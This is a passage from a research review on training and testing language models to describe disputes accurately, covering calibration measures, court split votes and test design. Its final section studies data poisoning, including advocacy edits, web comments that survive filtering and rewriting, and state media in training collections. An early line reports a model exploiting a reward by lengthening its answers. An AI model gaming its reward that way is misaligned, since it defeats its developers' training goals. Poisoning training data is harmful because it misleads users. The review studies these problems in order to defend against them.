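GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when told to give several views, but unlike the smaller models, it had not been trained on this kind of reference perspective. On OP-Bench, which takes its questions from elsewhere, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.359, compared with 0.326 for the prompted version and 0.441 for GPT-5.4. Training therefore improved on prompting by about 72% in the main test but only about 10% on OP-Bench. Qwen3-8B gained more on OP-Bench, rising from 0.337 to 0.428. Some of the gain in the main test probably comes from learning what the reference perspectives usually look like.

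The reward for distinct perspectives did little to improve coverage, but without it the model exploited the remaining reward, and its answers kept getting longer as training went on. Giving it as much weight as coverage lowered the score on questions with five perspectives from 54.6 to 43.7.

The formula doesn't penalise invented positions. If the model adds a sixth perspective that nobody holds, its coverage can't fall, and the answer remains fully distinct as long as the new perspective differs from the rest. The addition might even match a reference by luck. A developer could add a reward for validity, the share of the listed positions that match a reference. Three matches would give 0.6 if the model listed five positions and 0.3 if it listed ten. But this reward would also penalise the model for including a real position that the references had missed, so the references would need to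 be fairly complete.

The references in this study came from ValuePrism, a collection of situations paired with perspectives that a ChatGPT model generated and people then reviewed. They were not taken from positions that researchers had found people defending. Fu and colleagues removed many duplicates, and acknowledge that the collection may still lean toward the values of majority groups. An obvious next step would be to replace these perspectives with positions from real deliberation records, but nobody appears to have tried it.

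The replacement could be difficult because a program that compares meanings might wrongly match "A text message is written notice" with "A text message is not written notice", which share nearly every word. The reward also counts every reference equally, so a model would gain as much from including an eccentric objection as from including the view of most specialists. The reward doesn't depend on who holds a position, how much weight the answer gives it or whether the dispute has closed. A developer would need separate rewards for these or would have to rely on the written examples to teach them.

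### Training on conversational reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this reasoning often resembles a conversation. On 8,262 problems, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, asked and answered their own questions, shifted perspective and reconciled conflicting views more often than similar models without reasoning training.

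In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle and on identifying misinformation, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The models nonetheless began to question themselves and change perspective. Models that had first learned from examples of conversational reasoning improved faster than those that had learned from monologues, especially early in training. This happened with both Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

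Learning from arguments could therefore plausibly improve a model's reasoning, and talk pages contain plenty of arguments. But the experiment measured how quickly models learned to get the right answer. The models simulated the voices in their reasoning, and nobody checked whether any real person held the views those voices expressed.

Better reasoning could even work against an honest account of a dispute. The researchers counted several behaviours, including reconciliation, in which the model resolves the conflict between the voices. This is useful for an arithmetic puzzle, which has a right answer. If a model did the same with a dispute over the minimum wage, it might consider both sides carefully in its reasoning and then give the user only its conclusion. A developer who trains on conversational reasoning should separately score how well the final answer reports the disagreement.

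### Training a model to write consensus statements

Some training methods are designed to produce agreement. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions would accept. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them in small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits, then rated statements the model wrote for the group.

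The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla, a large model of the time, on the statements that people had rated as high quality. They also trained a reward model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. For each new question, the language model wrote 16 statements, and the system chose the one with the highest predicted value for the group. If the $n$ people in a group have predicted agreement $u_1$ to $u_n$, that value is

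$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the system gives to the least satisfied person. When $\alpha$ is zero, $W_\alpha$ is the ordinary average, so a statement with predicted agreement of 6, 6 and 1 ranks above one with 4, 4 and 4. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, only the lowest figure counts, and the second statement ranks higher. In practice, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

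The method worked well for its purpose. People preferred its statements to those of a model given only instructions more than 70% of the time, and to the best human opinion in the group more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some people's opinions, those people were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so the statements depended on what the group had written.

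The speed-limit question shows why such a statement would be a poor account of a dispute. One of three people wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The other two thought most limits were fine. The model's statement began with "we" believing the limits are currently appropriate, then recommended better enforcement and more education about pollution. Someone who read only the statement would not know that one person had supported lower limits. A separate risk is that rewarding agreement might make a model more persuasive.

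Part of the method could still be useful. A reward model could predict whether people would accept a statement as a fair description of their own position, instead of whether they agree with it. The DeliberationBank researchers similarly trained an automatic judge to rate how well summaries represented people's opinions. To train such a model on deliberation records, a developer would need ratings from people who hold the positions, but many participants in old disputes are hard to reach.

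### Training on real records

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a model on talk pages, peer reviews, dissents or standards archives to make it report disputes more honestly. Researchers have trained models on these kinds of records for other purposes, such as predicting which Wikipedia disputes will go to mediation or writing reviews of papers. The studies that trained models to give several views used answers by hired writers or machine-generated perspectives.

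A first experiment could be small, since Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred good answers might be enough, at least for general neutrality. One group of writers could answer questions about a set of disputes after reading only the finished articles, papers and majority opinions, while another group answers the same questions after reading the full records. The researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set of answers and test both copies on disputes that neither set covers. They should also test a copy that gets careful instructions but no extra training, since instructions alone helped PaLM 2 so much. If the copy trained on answers from the full records did no better than the others, the extra work of reading the records would be hard to justify.

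## Testing whether the model reports disputes accurately

A developer who has trained several copies of a model on different sets of answers needs more than one score to test them, because an account of a dispute can omit a position, invent one, give the right positions the wrong weight, or call a settled question open. Researchers have measures for several of these faults, mostly developed on other tasks. The same model can score well on one of the most common measures and poorly on another.

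### Coverage and validity

Let $H$ be the set of positions that people hold on a question and $M$ the set of positions in the model's answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* defines coverage and validity as

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}.$$

In the invented tenancy case, the judges took three positions. Suppose a model describes Adeyemi's and Castellano's, omits Brandt's, and adds two that no judge held, such as a demand for notice by registered post. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity 2/4.

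A deliberation record helps with both measures because it supplies the set $H$. The set may be incomplete, as with the reference perspectives that OP-GRPO used in training, and graders still have to decide when two wordings express the same position.

Neither measure accounts for weight. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies coverage to factions of simulated lawmakers and counts each faction equally, whatever its size. This protects minorities but does nothing to discourage false balance. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring mention and emphasis separately. In its clinical cases, models mentioned most of the values that favored each choice, with an average coverage of 0.86, but that score does not measure how much emphasis each value received. A developer testing accounts of disputes would also need a separate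 score for emphasis, based on the weights stored with each record.

### Two kinds of calibration

Other tests ask the model for a probability, such as the chance that a court will find for the tenant. Confidence calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_G$ by confidence and computes

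$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{|B_g|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_g)-\text{conf}(B_g)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the share of the group's predictions that were right and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. If a model is 80% confident about 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, that group has a gap of 10 percentage points. When several people have judged each case, testers usually count a prediction as right if it matches the majority.

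Human calibration is the match between the model's probabilities and the vote distribution. Baan and colleagues proposed a measure of it in 2022, called DistCE. If a share $p_k$ of the judges chose answer $k$ and the model gives it probability $q_k$, then for that case

$$\text{DistCE}=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|.$$

In a set of 100 cases, each decided by five votes to two for the same side, two models could both pick that side every time.

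| | Model that is always 100% confident | Model that is always 71.4% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match the majority | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.286 |
| DistCE | 0.286 | 0 |

The confident model is right every time, so its ECE is zero. But two of the seven judges disagreed, and it gave their side no probability, so its DistCE is ½ × (2/7 + 2/7), or 0.286. The other model matches the five-to-two split exactly, so its DistCE is zero. Since it is right 100% of the time but only 71.4% confident, its ECE is 0.286.

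The confident model is better at predicting who will win, and the other is better at estimating how the judges divided. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a 60-to-40 split and concludes that the two abilities are independent.

The conflict disappears if the tester counts as correct the answer of one person drawn at random from those who judged the case, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* does (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In the example, a randomly drawn judge agrees with the majority about 71 times in 100, so the model with 71.4% confidence has an ECE close to zero and the confident model has an ECE of about 0.29. Anyone who reports an ECE on disputed cases should therefore specify whose answer counted as correct.

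DistCE has weaknesses too, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives examples of two. If people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, its DistCE is only 0.1, even though it gives no weight to a view that one person in ten holds. Averages can also hide mistakes about who holds a view. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favor a proposal, a model that reverses the two figures still predicts the overall 50% correctly, despite being off by 60 percentage points for each group.

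### The split-vote study

The most relevant test on real deliberation records uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A chamber of seven judges decides most contested cases there, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears a few. The judges vote separately on each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant says a state has violated. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) collected the votes from about 11,000 cases, which contain 17,604 pairs of a case and an article. Only about 7% of these pairs had a split vote. In about 60% of the split chamber votes, a single judge dissented.

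The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model pretrained on legal text, to read the facts of a case and predict which articles the court would find violated. They tested it on later cases than those in the training data. They compared ordinary training with two methods that might improve calibration. The first was training on soft labels, in this case the judges' votes. The second was temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a single number, the temperature, without retraining the model. The temperature is chosen on separate cases, and a value above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%.

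The table gives the results as percentages. The F1 score combines the share of real violations that the model found with the share of its findings that were correct, so higher is better. Lower is better for the other two measures.

| Measure and method | Unanimous (1,463 pairs) | Split (112 pairs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary training | 69.3 | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| F1, soft labels | 67.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
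| ECE, ordinary training | 23.3 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| ECE, soft labels | 22.0 | 28.5 | 22.3 |
| ECE, temperature scaling | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| DistCE, ordinary training | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| DistCE, soft labels | 24.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |
| DistCE, temperature scaling | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 |

Split cases were harder for the model. Soft labels barely changed DistCE on them, from 41.0 to 40.7, and predictions of the outcome got worse. This may be because the judges were unanimous on 93% of the pairs, where a soft label is the same as an ordinary label, so the model had few examples of disagreement to learn from.

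Temperature scaling looks much better on split cases, where it cut DistCE to 28.3, but it raised DistCE from 26.2 to 36.6 overall. The chosen temperature was 5.5, which turns a 99% prediction into about 70% and a 90% prediction into about 60%. This flattening brings the model closer to a divided court and takes it further from a unanimous one. Always answering 50% would do about as well on split cases. It would be off by 36 points on a six-to-one vote, 21 on a five-to-two vote and 7 on a four-to-three vote, which averages roughly 27 if six in ten splits have a lone dissenter. Xu and colleagues also reject the idea that temperature scaling improved human calibration, because fewer of the adjusted predictions closely matched the votes.

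The large fall in ECE still reflects a real improvement in calibration. The model often predicted the wrong outcome, so its confidence should have been moderate, even in cases that seven judges found easy. After temperature scaling, its confidence matched its own accuracy more closely but was less informative about how the judges voted. A developer who wants both kinds of information should ask a model for two numbers, its confidence in the outcome and the share of judges it expects to agree.

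The researchers also measured how much the text of a case helped the model reach the right outcome. On average, it helped much less in split cases than in unanimous ones. Among the split cases, however, how much it helped was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided.

The test had only 112 split pairs, and Xu and colleagues did not test any large language models, so the study is better evidence about the measures and the two methods than about what current models can do.

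### Separating disagreement data from recalibration

Later studies help explain why temperature scaling gave such mixed results. Developers normally choose the temperature by comparing predictions with majority labels. Tao and colleagues show the problem with this using an artificial dataset with two groups of points on which everyone agrees and a third on which 70% of people choose one label and 30% another. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn individual labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, because it made the model more confident about the disputed points.

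Fitting the adjustment to the vote distribution works better. On photographs, sentence pairs and images of skin lesions, the best method of this kind had an ECE against individual labels 55 to 87% lower than that of ordinary temperature scaling, though the disagreement about skin lesions was simulated. A version that used one randomly chosen person's label for each item did about as well as one that used everyone's, because individual differences average out over thousands of items. Developers could therefore use records that preserve only one vote per case, if that vote was chosen at random. They would still need cases with several votes each to test the result.

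In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found the same problem in all nine combinations of models and data tested. Dogah used the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares for each case, then averages over all cases. In the 100-case example, the confident model would score 2 × 0.286², or 0.163, and the other model would score 0. Fitting the temperature to majority labels instead of vote distributions worsened the score by an average of 0.079 for language but only 0.003 for images. The largest gaps came from sentence pairs on which the models were right only about half the time, and all the models were small, so the language figure may not apply to current chatbots.

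A model trained on soft labels may improve only because it has become less confident. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the value of the disagreement data. Five people had rated each of 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram as mild, moderate, severe or not bullying at all. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of them. The researchers started with a model trained on majority labels and improved it one step at a time.

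| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| A more flexible adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| A more flexible adjustment, fitted to vote distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote distributions as well | 0.137 | 70% |
| Best possible score with five ratings per comment | 0.069 | 100% |

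Most of the gain came from correcting overconfidence, which required no information about who disagreed. The vote distributions also helped, but much less. On two other datasets, one on irony and one on abuse, temperature scaling recovered 63% and 27% of the possible improvement respectively, and fitting a more flexible adjustment to the vote distributions added nothing.

This seems to conflict with the court study, where temperature scaling made the overall match with the votes worse. The results probably differ because nearly every Instagram comment had divided its raters, so a less confident model was usually closer to them, while the judges had nearly always agreed. Even on the comments, the models did worst where the raters were unanimous, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 where they had split three to two. Whether temperature scaling appears to help can therefore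 depend on how many disputes the tester includes.

Most of these differences would not have shown up in accuracy scores. Before any adjustment, the models trained on majority labels and on vote distributions had similar F1 scores (0.685 and 0.696) but very different Brier scores (0.294 and 0.155). Developers comparing soft labels with ordinary labels should first adjust both models in the same way. Otherwise, they will credit the disagreement data with fixing overconfidence that the adjustment could have fixed.

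Collecting more votes can improve a model by correcting wrong labels as well as by recording disagreement. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) controlled for the corrections by having people relabel images of handwritten digits, then training some models on the new vote distributions and others on the new majority labels. Training on the distributions still improved accuracy a little, but it mainly improved calibration on difficult images. The models were tiny and the task was simple, but the control would be just as useful for deliberation records, where a closer reading of a thread might both reveal a dissent and correct the recorded outcome.

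### Does reasoning help models predict disagreement?

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues tested whether this training helps a model predict how people will disagree about hate speech, emotions in online posts, and which chatbot replies are better. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models in its family with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

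On the most disputed items, the reasoning models beat the ordinary ones in only 18% of matched comparisons. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Yet asking an ordinary chat model to reason step by step improved its predictions in 70% of comparisons, so the cause may be how reasoning models are trained rather than reasoning itself. The researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer relied on everyone applying the labelling instructions in the same way, while the ordinary model's answer took into account people with different backgrounds.

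The method of asking mattered even more. A tester can ask a model what share of people would choose an answer, or have it answer ten times and count the results. Asking for the share was better in 98% of comparisons on disputed items.

None of the models did well on these items. The researchers had chosen items on which between a third and a half of the people were in the minority, so a program that always answered 50% could never be off by more than 17 percentage points. Averaged across model sizes, the language models were off by 19 to 29 points, whether or not they reasoned first. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels were more accurate on four of the five datasets, which somewhat supports training on real votes. The language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may predict disagreement better.

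### Confidence levels in climate reports

The IPCC's climate reports allow a different kind of test because their authors attach a level of confidence to many of the findings. For *CLIMATEX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth collected 8,094 such statements from the panel's latest reports, hid the confidence levels and asked models to choose among low, medium, high and very high. On 300 test statements, GPT-4 got up to 47% right, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of about 36% for three educated non-experts. The models tended to overstate confidence in findings that the IPCC had rated low or medium.

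Two years later, the same team tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, well above GPT-3.5's 39.7% but only slightly above GPT-4's best result from 2023. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the team had fine-tuned on the other statements, scored 53.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident when the team let it think for longer.

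With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than long reasoning, and they may well be right. But the model may simply have looked up the answers, since the IPCC's reports are online and give each of these statements with its confidence level in brackets. That would be useful to someone asking about climate change, but it is weak evidence that the model could assess a dispute for which nobody has published a rating.

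For live disagreements, a test would be more informative if it asked for the IPCC's separate ratings of evidence and agreement.

### Scoring written answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about a dispute get prose, with no probability attached. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether prose based on a set of documents acknowledges the conflicts among them. A language model breaks the answer into single claims and compares each claim with each document, marking the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The first score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second is the average, over all claims, of

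$$\frac{D^-}{D^++D^-},$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting documents. Lower is better on both. If three documents support the claim that cats understand human emotions and one contradicts it, the claim counts as conflicting and adds 1/4 to the second score's average. A more careful claim, such as that experts disagree about cats, might have the support of all four.

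Gemini 3.5 Flash identified conflicts with about 93% accuracy on ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with documents. When the researchers examined 50 of its errors, 28 came from mistakes in the original labels.

They then asked three other models to write short reports from 100 sets of conflicting documents. The prompts gave either no guidance about conflicts, brief advice to hedge, or detailed rules about attributing claims and noting conflicts. The table shows the share of the reports' claims that ignored a conflict, according to the first score.

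| Model | No guidance | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Instructions appear to have made little difference, but this may be partly because of how the answers were scored. An honest account should contain sentences like "The majority held that a text is written notice, and the dissenters held that it is not." If the program splits this sentence into two claims and drops the attributions, each claim contradicts one of the sides, and the answer scores worse for reporting both. Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the detailed rules. A version of the score for deliberation records would need to keep each claim attached to its speaker.

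ConflictScore also treats every document as equally reliable. On a settled question, one conspiracy website could cause a correct statement to be counted as conflicting, and training a model to lower its ConflictScore would then teach it false balance. However, the score was useful as feedback on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Four models revised their answers after receiving a list of detected conflicts, and all four improved. The largest gain was from 84.9% to 89.0%.

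In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,209 participants, chosen to be representative of the United States, for a study of 60 questions and eight models. According to the project's website, each person rated how well an answer represented their own view, and the researchers used the ratings to sort people into opinion groups. An answer covers a group if the group's average rating passes a threshold of 4. The OvertonScore is the share of groups that the answer covers.

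The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest, so a typical answer left well over half of the opinion groups feeling poorly represented. Because people judged how well the answers represented their own views, the score is better evidence of fair description than a program's estimate of whether two sentences match. But it gives every group equal credit, and a person can feel represented by an answer that repeats a false belief. It also doesn't test whether the answer identifies who holds each view or how a dispute closed. Longer answers may have an advantage, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* notes this risk for its own version of the measure.

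Because such studies are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from people's ratings. It is therefore useful for comparing versions of a model during development, but the correlation does not establish that it can judge a single answer, and the researchers do not present it as a replacement for people. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took sides when they acted as judges of such questions. An automatic grader that leans toward one side might mark down a fair account of the other.

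*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes PluralEval, the closest test to a talk page. PluralEval breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so a tester should ask each question both with and without a stated opinion.

### Why a vote share is not the chance of being right

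DistCE rewards a model for predicting that 71.4% of judges will favor the landlord. If the model then tells a user that the landlord has a 71.4% chance of being right, it has made a mistake that all of these scores could miss.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two figures can be. Suppose a question has a true answer, both answers look equally likely before the vote, and each voter independently has the same chance $c$ of finding the true one. After a vote of $a$ to $b$, the chance that the majority is right is

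$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{a-b}}.$$

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a five-to-two vote gives the majority a 77% chance of being right. The chance is 93% if each voter is right 70% of the time, and 50% if they are all guessing. For a given level of accuracy, the chance depends only on how many more votes the majority has than the minority. With voters who are right 60% of the time, votes of 3 to 0, 5 to 2 and 52 to 49 all give 77%, although the majority's share of the vote is 100%, 71% and 51% respectively.

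Real voters are also not independent. Judges read the same briefs, reviewers read one another's comments, and Wikipedia editors may rely on the same newspaper article. When people share a source of error, ten votes may provide little more evidence than one. If most of them share a misconception, the majority is probably wrong.

For some questions, no fact could make the percentage right or wrong. A vote on whether tenants' security matters more than landlords' convenience measures support for two values, and no later discovery could show that 71% was too high. Also, when a ruling binds lower courts, as in the tenancy case, the size of the vote doesn't change the law.

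A small panel is also a rough guide to opinion outside the panel. If seven judges were a random sample from a profession that divided five to two, their vote share would typically differ from the profession's by about 17 percentage points. It is safest for a model to report the count itself, "five of the seven judges", and to give any estimate of who is right separately, with supporting evidence.

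### A practical test set

A developer could combine these measures in a test with three groups of questions. Each group detects a shortcut that could earn a model a high score on another group.

| Group | Where to find examples | What a good answer does | Shortcut it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out disputes | Split decisions, stale requests for comment that a reader has confirmed are live, reviews with lasting objections | Gives the main positions, their reasons and holders, and what they disagree about | Repeating the commonest answer |
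| Settled controls | Unanimous rulings, well-established science with vocal dissenters, questions that nobody disputes | Gives the answer plainly | Saying that experts disagree about everything |
| Later-resolved cases | Overruled decisions, replaced standards, factual disputes that better evidence has settled | Gives the answer for the date in the question and reports what changed | Treating an old record as current |

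"Held-out" means that the developer keeps the whole dispute out of training, including newspaper articles and other records about it. If only the talk page were removed, the model could still repeat what it had learned from other sources. The safest disputes to use are those that began after the model's training data ends. Some should also come from a type of record that the model did not train on, to test, for example, whether a model trained on court opinions can describe an argument between engineers.

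There should be about as many settled controls as disputes, and the two should look alike. If every question about a court is a live dispute and every control is about geography, a model can learn to recognise the subject and ignore the evidence. Unanimous cases from the same court would be better controls. The developer should report results for the two groups separately, since the studies of temperature scaling show how easily the wrong change can improve an average score.

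Testers can use disputes that were later resolved to check both a model's historical accuracy and its foresight. To check historical accuracy, they can ask about *Betts v. Brady* as of 1950 and as of today, and see whether the model gives the right law for each date. Testing foresight requires factual disputes that were resolved after the model's training ended, because any current model has read about *Gideon*. This part of the test should exclude disputes about values. The model states how likely each position is to prove correct, and the tester computes the expected calibration error (ECE) once the answers are known. Disputes that get resolved are probably easier than the rest, so a good result would not prove that the model is well calibrated on the others.

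For each written answer, graders can record coverage, validity, and whether it credits each position to the right people, gives emphasis that fits the stored weights, and describes the closure correctly. Graders should not know which copy of the model wrote the answer. Where possible, some graders should hold the disputed positions, as in the Overton study. An automatic grader can mark most of the answers once people have checked a sample of its marks from each group. The labels also need checking. Xu and colleagues found inconsistent outcomes in about 2% of their training data, and their first set of rules for extracting votes made many more mistakes than the final one.

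Separately, the tester can ask the model for the expected vote share and compute DistCE. Two useful baselines would be a program that always answers 50% and one that always predicts unanimity, because a trained model that can't beat both has learned little about where people disagree.

The test needs enough questions to keep the margin of error small. For a score of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points with 200 questions in a group and about 11 with 50. A developer who finds that training on full records raised coverage from 80% to 83% on 50 disputes would need to collect more disputes before concluding that the records helped.

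## Protecting the records from manipulation

Anyone can comment on a Wikipedia talk page or join an IETF mailing list, and many discussions there have only a handful of participants, so two or three determined people can add a position to the record. This is a bigger problem for models trained to report disputes. A model that repeats the most common answer would probably ignore a manufactured position, but a model rewarded for covering the positions in the record gets as much credit for including a manufactured one as a real one.

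Suppose editors are arguing about whether an article on a pesticide should mention harm to bees. People could manipulate the discussion in several ways, each damaging the record differently.

| Form | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Someone cites a study that does not exist | Adds a false reason |
| Coordinated but accurate advocacy | A beekeepers' group adds true, sourced sentences to forty articles | Changes the emphasis, although every sentence would pass a fact-check |
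| False identities | One employee of the manufacturer argues through eight accounts | Inflates the number of people who seem to hold a position |
| Machine-written participation | A program posts fluent objections | May add a position that nobody holds |

Any of these could serve as data poisoning, which means planting text where developers will collect it for training, in order to change what a model says. Accurate advocacy is the hardest to judge. Wikipedia lets people with a cause edit articles if they follow its rules, but prohibits recruiting others to sway a decision.

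### The animal-welfare edits

Volunteers in the group Pro-Animal Wikipedians add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on supermarkets, restaurant chains, politicians and related subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines the group's 125 edits to 115 articles. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the researchers recommend Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI, so they had some interest in finding an effect. They disclose their ties to animal-welfare organisations.

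They used three methods on small models from Meta's Llama family. The first, TrackStar, estimates which documents matter most to a question by comparing how training on each would change the model. The researchers paired 36 of the group's sections with other sections from the same articles, such as a company's history. They asked 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 unrelated questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. The group's sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring documents for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

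The second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model's predictions would change if the developer left a document out of training. The researchers fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random Wikipedia excerpts, and repeated this five times with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions all came from the group, compared with between four and six of the top ten for the unrelated questions.

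Finally, they trained one copy of the model on the group's text and another on the random text. The first copy was better at predicting the group's text, with a perplexity of 8.4 compared with 12.4 (lower is better). The abstract describes this as a test on held-out text, but according to the methods section, the researchers tested the copies on the same two sets of text they had used for training.

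The effect was specific to the topic, as the researchers claim, but none of the comparison text was about animal welfare. The results therefore show that text about animal welfare affects how a model handles questions on that subject, which would probably be true whoever had written it. They don't show that this group's choice of emphasis had an effect. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they measured the models' predictions rather than what a chatbot says to users.

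They nonetheless conclude that the edits have already shaped how the most advanced models handle animal welfare, although they didn't test any of those models. They argue that the effect should be only two to five times weaker than in the experiments, because developers repeat Wikipedia's text during training and other websites contain the same facts.

That estimate seems to use the wrong baseline. It compares a large model's training data with the trillion or so tokens that the researchers assume a small model was trained on, but the effects they measured came from sets of 72 and 236 documents, half of which were the group's. If each of the group's 118 sections had 300 tokens, they would make up about two billionths of a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Repeating them nine times would raise that to about 20 billionths. Current models may well have learned some facts from the edits, but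 we can't tell from the study how much difference the edits made.

Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred deliberation records is much closer to the experiment. If one group contributed to dozens of those records, the model's answers could reflect that group's emphasis. This could happen even if everything the group wrote was true, because its opponents may not have organised.

### Public comments as a route into training data

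*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines reader comments on web pages. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted text into saved copies of pages. They then processed the copies with the tools that developers of the open model Olmo 3 use to prepare training text.

They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. The tool that converts a page into plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data:

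$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,\text{ or }0.13\%.$$

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of web pages would be a larger share of the documents in Olmo 3's training collection than Wikipedia's 0.067%. But that comparison assumes someone has posted on every page in the collection that has comments. Fewer than a quarter of those pages accept comments from people without an account, and some sites block automated posts in ways that a saved copy doesn't reveal. Other developers may filter their data differently.

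Some developers have a model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. In a test of this step, 65.3% of rewritten documents still contained an inserted claim that one company or product was better than another, while strings of random characters survived in only about 1%. Rewriting therefore removes text that looks strange, but a false opinion in ordinary English is likely to get through.

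To find out whether the surviving text changes a model, the researchers trained small models on web text with inserted claims, such as that one aircraft maker is better than its rival. These claims made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the table, "instruction tuning" means fine-tuning on example conversations.

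| Model size and stage | Without inserted claims | With inserted claims |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 54.0% |

After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. When the claims had no question and answer labels, the largest model kept none of it. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so it's hard to say whether the trend continues.

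The instruction-tuning data also contained no inserted claims. A developer who fine-tunes on deliberation records can't rely on fine-tuning to weaken a manipulated record, because the record would enter the model during fine-tuning.

### State-backed influence

Governments can produce far more text than volunteers can. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training collection, for text matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate of matches with Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

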